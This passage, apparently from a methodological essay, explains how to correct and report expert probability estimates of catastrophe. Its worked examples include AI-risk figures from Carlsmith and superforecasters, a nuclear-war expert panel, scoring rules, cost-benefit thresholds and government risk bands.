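Robins later called the corrections a mistake and dropped two of them. Most of the failed prophecies had come from people who, unlike the scientists now warning about AI, lacked relevant expertise. The calm had also ended. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help slow AI development.

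Robins still included the superforecasters, whose median estimate in a 2026 survey was a 0.88 per cent chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The final number, 17.42 per cent, is a weighted average that gives 60 per cent of the weight to that estimate and 40 per cent to Robins's own new product of 42.22 per cent. The same weights on the log-odds scale would have given 4.9 per cent. Robins acknowledges that the choice of weight and scale was largely arbitrary. So although the double counting is gone, the final number still depends heavily on how Robins combined the two figures.

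To avoid correcting twice, an analyst can list each correction with the evidence behind it. If "selection", "outside view" and "superforecasters disagree" all rest on the same survey, they support only one correction. The analyst can also ask the expert what number they had in mind before any adjustment for modesty or caution.

### The superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's premises

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. In September 2022, 21 of them, working alone, gave probabilities for the premises and for the whole argument. They then discussed the questions online, other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could update their answers until May 2023. The table compares the final medians with Carlsmith's original figures.

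| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 3. Safety much harder | 40 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95 per cent | 40 per cent |
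| Product | 5.1 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| Stated overall | About 5 per cent | 1 per cent |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three lower ones. The first four premises multiply to 13.5 per cent for Carlsmith and 10.4 per cent for the superforecasters, so they nearly agree about the chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage. Almost all of their disagreement is about what happens afterwards. The last two premises multiply to 38 per cent for Carlsmith and 2 per cent for the superforecasters.

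If the superforecasters are right, lowering Carlsmith's probabilities for all the premises would make three of them less accurate. Part of the remaining gap comes from premise 6, which depends on values rather than forecasting. With Carlsmith's 95 per cent for that premise, the superforecasters' product would be 0.5 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent.

Their stated overall figure of 1 per cent is almost five times their product. This looks like a contradiction, but medians don't have to multiply, even when everyone in the group is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people judge two steps:

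| Person | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Ben | 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Cara | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Median | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 9 per cent |

The medians for the steps multiply to 1 per cent, but the median estimate that both steps happen is 9 per cent. Ana and Ben agree on the total but disagree about which step is less likely. If Cara had said 50 per cent for each step, the medians would have multiplied to 25 per cent, while the median total would have stayed at 9 per cent. Multiplying the medians can therefore understate or overstate the group's estimate.

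The superforecasters' review produced gaps in both directions. In September 2022, the product of the median estimates for the premises was 0.9 per cent, while the median overall answer was 0.3 per cent. By May 2023, the product had fallen below the overall answer. An analyst could therefore have concluded that splitting an estimate makes it too high or too low, depending on which set of answers they used.

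Ordinary means have a similar problem when the same people tend to give high probabilities to several premises. Geometric means do multiply, as long as each person's own numbers do, but one superforecaster gave premise 5 a probability of 0.0 per cent, which makes its geometric mean zero. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates warns that "means are misleading" when conditional probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe was 1.6 per cent.

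To find out whether a gap is a real inconsistency, the analyst has to look at individual forecasters. In September 2022, about a dozen of the 21 superforecasters gave an overall answer that matched the product of the probabilities they gave the premises, allowing for rounding, but a few did not. One forecaster's probabilities multiply to 0.4 per cent, but their overall answer was 15 per cent. Another's multiply to 0.007 per cent, but their overall answer was 5 per cent, about 700 times higher.

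When someone's overall answer is higher than their product, they may be thinking of routes that the premises leave out. They may also have estimated the later premises without imagining that the earlier ones had come true, which is the main error in the multiple-stage fallacy. If the overall answer is lower, they may have a general doubt about the argument that they didn't express in any premise, or they may have misread a question. No value of a or b can distinguish these cases, but a short conversation often could. The reviewers' survey included a question about whether their product differed from what they would have said directly, and in which direction.

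Lifland's answers give a well-explained gap between the product of the steps and the final number. Lifland's probabilities for the premises multiply to 30 per cent, which is also Lifland's figure for the scenario Carlsmith described. For any existential catastrophe involving AI, Lifland gave 35 to 40 per cent. The extra 5 to 10 points cover other routes to catastrophe, which an analyst could dispute separately.

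Another check is to compare answers to related questions. The superforecasters gave a 40 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6 per cent chance that loss of control leads to extinction or drastically curtails humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4 per cent, compared with their 1 per cent for Carlsmith's scenario by 2070. The two figures are compatible because the first covers another 130 years in which a catastrophe could occur.

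The nuclear panel's experts gave a total without steps, so a correction to their 5 per cent belongs on the total. Halving the odds of that total gives 2.6 per cent. If the analyst instead split it into the 40, 25 and 50 per cent steps used earlier to illustrate the chain rule and halved the odds of each, the result would be 1.2 per cent, but the extra reduction would come entirely from steps the analyst had made up. It would be more useful to ask each expert for their own steps and compare the product with the total that expert gave directly.

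## Reporting and using a corrected estimate

The nuclear panel's estimate of 5 per cent can now serve as a worked example of the whole procedure, from wording the question to making a decision that depends on the answer.

### Recording the estimate and the proposed corrections

In their question, Williams and colleagues required the 10 million deaths to fall within a five-year period but didn't specify whether deaths from a later famine count. The experts answered between March and May 2024, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

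Even before any correction for bias, the estimate is lower for the years left after December 2026, because part of the period has passed without a catastrophe. If the yearly risk is constant, the remaining chance is about 4.4 per cent. The calculations below use the original period so that they match the published figures.

The table lists corrections that an analyst might propose. All of them apply to the total, because the experts gave no steps.

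| Correction | Grounds | 5 per cent becomes | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | "People exaggerate dangers" | 2.6 per cent | Nobody measured the factor |
| Remove the severity effect | Orchard experiments | 2 to 4.5 per cent | Volunteers judging coloured grids |
| Extremize, b = 1.5 | Averaged forecasts in tournaments | 1.2 per cent | The experts share most of their evidence |
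| Undo overconfidence, b = 0.75 | Individual forecasts in the IARPA tournament | 10 per cent | The 5 per cent is a median |
| Average with the superforecasters | Similar accuracy in the XPT | 2.3 per cent | Both groups may share an error |
| Average with the base rate | 79 quiet years and Jeffreys's prior | About 7 per cent | The prior is an assumption |

Some of these corrections overlap. The severity effect and the way people become experts could both help explain why the experts' figure is higher than the superforecasters', so averaging the two groups removes part of any such bias. If an analyst halves the experts' odds, averages the result with the superforecasters' 1 per cent and then applies the smaller severity correction, the estimate falls to 1.4 per cent, but all three reductions may rest on the same suspicion about experts.

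The base rate overlaps with the experts' estimate too, since participants who gave low estimates often cited the quiet years since 1945.

The two averages at the bottom of the table have the best support, and they move the estimate in opposite directions. Giving the experts, the superforecasters and the base rate equal weight on the log-odds scale produces 3.9 per cent, not far below the original. A decision-maker could receive the result like this:

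| Estimate | Chance by 2045 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, as stated | 5 per cent | Median of 110; middle half 1 to 18.5 per cent |
| Superforecasters, as stated | 1 per cent | Median of 41; middle half 0.15 to 2.3 per cent |
| Base rate alone | 11 per cent | 79 quiet years and Jeffreys's prior |
| Equal mix of all three | 3.9 per cent | No good evidence for preferring one of them |
| Experts, odds halved | 2.6 per cent | No source for the factor; included for comparison |

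The raw figure stays in the table so that readers can undo a correction they reject. It also guards against correcting twice.

### Keeping the costs of error out of the probability

Underestimating the risk of nuclear war could be far worse than overestimating it, so some scholars conclude that forecasting tournaments should punish underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than overestimates. Karger and colleagues disagree. They want forecasters to report what they believe, and decision-makers to consider the unequal harm from the two errors when they set priorities.

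A little algebra shows what the heavier penalty would do. Suppose a tournament multiplies a forecaster's penalty by k whenever the catastrophe happens. Under both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, the forecaster then does best by reporting

reported odds = k × believed odds

If k is 10, someone who believes 1 per cent should say 9.2 per cent, and someone who believes 5 per cent should say 34 per cent. Readers can't tell what the forecaster believes unless they know k, and if they do, they can divide the reported odds by ten to recover the belief, so the penalty has achieved nothing.

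Padding an estimate also makes it unsuitable for use in different decisions. A government planning shelters and an insurer setting a premium face different consequences if the estimate is wrong, so they need different margins for caution. Each can add its own margin to an unpadded estimate of 5 per cent.

The best argument for deliberately inflating an estimate is that policymakers might ignore any risk below some "noticeability threshold", such as 1 per cent, even when a billion lives are at stake. Karger and colleagues would rather teach policymakers to take small probabilities seriously, because exaggeration would damage forecasters' credibility. But people who expect disaster soon may not care much about credibility decades from now, and Karger and colleagues predict that they will be the most likely to overestimate risks and to deny doing so on purpose. If this prediction is right, readers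 will start to discount every high estimate, including the honest ones.

The ordinary logarithmic score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability implied by their beliefs, with no extra margin for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that the score already pushes estimates up because its penalty for a mistaken zero is unlimited. They think an unsure forecaster will therefore choose the higher end of a range. But suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 per cent. The score rewards an answer of 5.05 per cent, the average of the two. This is higher than the geometric mean of 1 per cent, but it is the event's probability given those beliefs.

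### A decision that the corrections don't change

The panel also judged policies, including a secure network that leaders of nuclear-armed states could use to talk during a crisis. The median expert thought that the network would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25 per cent, and that $500 million of funding would raise its chance of being set up from 15 to 25 per cent. The funding would therefore cut the risk by about 2.5 per cent (0.10 × 0.25). This figure is rough, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the experts' individual products. Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what a policy would cause, and to ignore what an agreement would reveal about relations between the countries, so the figure is an estimate of the funding's own effect on the risk.

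The funding is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above

threshold = cost ÷ (share of risk removed × loss)

If a government is willing to pay $1 million to prevent a death, a catastrophe that kills 10 million people is a loss of $10 trillion, and the threshold is 0.2 per cent. Every figure in the decision-maker's table is higher, so the government should fund the network whether it believes the experts, the superforecasters or the analyst who halved the odds.

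The superforecasters were less hopeful about the network. They thought it would cut the risk by 15 per cent and that the money would raise its chances from 10 to 18 per cent. With those numbers the threshold is 0.42 per cent, still below their own estimate of 1 per cent.

If one kind of error is worse than the other, this formula should account for it. A government that especially wants to avoid a nuclear war can count each death twice, which halves the threshold without changing the probability.

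### A decision that they do change

Now suppose the government has only $500 million to spend, and a health programme would prevent one death for every $60,000. The network is then the better use of the money only if it prevents deaths for less than $60,000 each.

| Probability used | Average deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 11 per cent | 27,500 | $18,000 |
| 5 per cent | 12,500 | $40,000 |
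| 2.6 per cent | 6,500 | $77,000 |
| 1 per cent | 2,500 | $200,000 |

The threshold is now 3.3 per cent, so the network is the better use of the money at the experts' 5 per cent, but the health programme is better at 2.6 per cent. The choice of where to spend half a billion dollars would then depend on the analyst's unsupported factor of two.

The equal mix of 3.9 per cent only narrowly favours the network, and different weights could reverse that. When a result is this close, more work on the probability is worth paying for. So is work on the loss, because 10 million deaths is the minimum that counts as a catastrophe. If the average catastrophe killed 50 million people, the threshold would fall to 0.67 per cent and even the superforecasters' figure would favour the network.

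### Whether governments should use such numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of extinction from AI as research, but not as a basis for public policy. A government that restricts what people may do has to justify the restriction to them, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's hunch can justify it.

They also argue that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the exact probability of every event, and a second gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1 per cent. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would have the better average score, you would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

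But average scores are an inefficient way to look for this error. The second forecaster's "1 per cent" events happen about 0.5 per cent of the time, and detecting an error of that size takes about 2,000 forecasts of 1 per cent. Only about a hundredth of all the forecasts are of 1 per cent, so the test needs about 200,000 forecasts in total. That is still far more than anyone could collect for extinction, but the habit is detectable in principle.

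In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) replies to similar doubts about foreign policy. James Mattis, a former US defence secretary, had written that nobody can scientifically predict the outcome of a military action. Friedman answers that if so, nobody could say one plan is more likely to succeed than another. Anyone who supports a plan must believe that its chances are good enough to justify the harm and expense. Similarly, if a government accepts the other figures for the crisis network and has no better use for the money, but still refuses to fund it, it is acting as if the risk of catastrophe were below 0.2 per cent.

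Karger and colleagues make the same point about proposals to protect society against every extreme event without estimating probabilities. Such protection is extremely expensive, so someone has to choose which events to protect against first, and that choice requires estimates of how probable they are.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that governments can avoid probabilities altogether, but it doesn't show that the published ones are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. That is sensible when such policies exist, but it would exclude a crisis network that was worth its cost if the risk were 1 per cent and useless if it were zero. One reader pointed out that if the estimates are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary.

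### Ranges and rankings

Numbers convey probabilities more clearly than words do. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, America's military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. Kennedy took the phrase as an endorsement, according to Friedman. The officer who wrote the report later said that the chiefs had meant about three in ten.

Numbers can confuse people too. In 2011 President Obama's advisers gave estimates from 30 to 95 per cent for the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, and Obama complained that the discussion had produced more confusion. It might have helped to decide how high the probability had to be to justify a raid. If any probability above 30 per cent was enough, the advisers didn't need to settle their disagreement.

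Ranges work the same way. The middle half of the nuclear experts' answers, 1 to 18.5 per cent, lies entirely above the 0.2 per cent threshold, so the range is enough for that decision. It isn't enough to choose between the network and the health programme, because 3.3 per cent falls inside it. It also doesn't limit how wrong the experts could be, since half of them answered outside it.

Official risk registers often give likelihoods in bands. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sorts 95 risks into five bands and gives "nuclear miscalculation" between other countries a chance of 1 to 5 per cent. The guide assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. The event also differs from the panel's. The 2023 entry, the UK Government's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, describes a limited nuclear war between two other states, followed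 by famine.

Reporting an estimate as a band can exaggerate or hide a correction. Over five years, the panel's estimate is equivalent to 1.2 per cent, and halving the odds lowers that to 0.6 per cent, which moves it down a band. Over two years, the same correction lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent but leaves it in the same band.

Bands can also put threats in the wrong order, as *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns. Suppose threat A has a 4.9 per cent chance of killing 900 people and threat B has a 5.1 per cent chance of killing 250. If the probabilities fall in different bands but the death tolls fall in the same one, B ranks higher, although A would kill 44 people on average and B 13.

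Precision seems worth keeping, at least on ordinary questions. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues found that rounding 888,328 forecasts of world events into the kind of categories intelligence analysts use made them less accurate. This doesn't show that anyone can tell a 5 per cent risk of nuclear catastrophe from a 4 per cent one. The British register offers a reasonable compromise. According to the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), each score has a confidence rating, and a chart shows how uncertain it is. The panel's 5 per cent could be reported with the same information instead of being replaced by a band.

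Officials can also plan around scenarios. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) cites a recommendation to use them when little is known about an event's likelihood. A scenario can help a government decide what to stockpile, but not whether the money would save more lives elsewhere.

### Signs of a bad correction

A factor with no source is the easiest sign to spot. An analyst who halves the odds should be able to name a set of forecasts, or an experiment, in which the stated odds were about twice as high as they should have been. It also helps to apply the factor to the same experts' other estimates. They gave China a 25 per cent chance of invading Taiwan by 2030, and halving those odds gives 14 per cent. An analyst who accepts the 25 per cent but corrects the 5 per cent needs a reason for treating them differently.

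Another warning sign is that all the corrections go in the same direction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they discuss only reasons why estimates of AI risk might be too high. They argue that people who want restrictions must defend the high estimates used to justify them. That is a fair way to assign the burden of proof, but it can't produce a corrected probability because it leaves out reasons to raise the estimate.

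The hardest sign to detect is that the analyst chose the size of the correction after seeing the result. Cutting the experts' odds by just over a third would change the decision between the crisis network and the health programme, and an analyst who already prefers the health programme can easily find a reason for a cut that large. Writing down the values of a and b, with their sources, before anyone works out the threshold guards against this.
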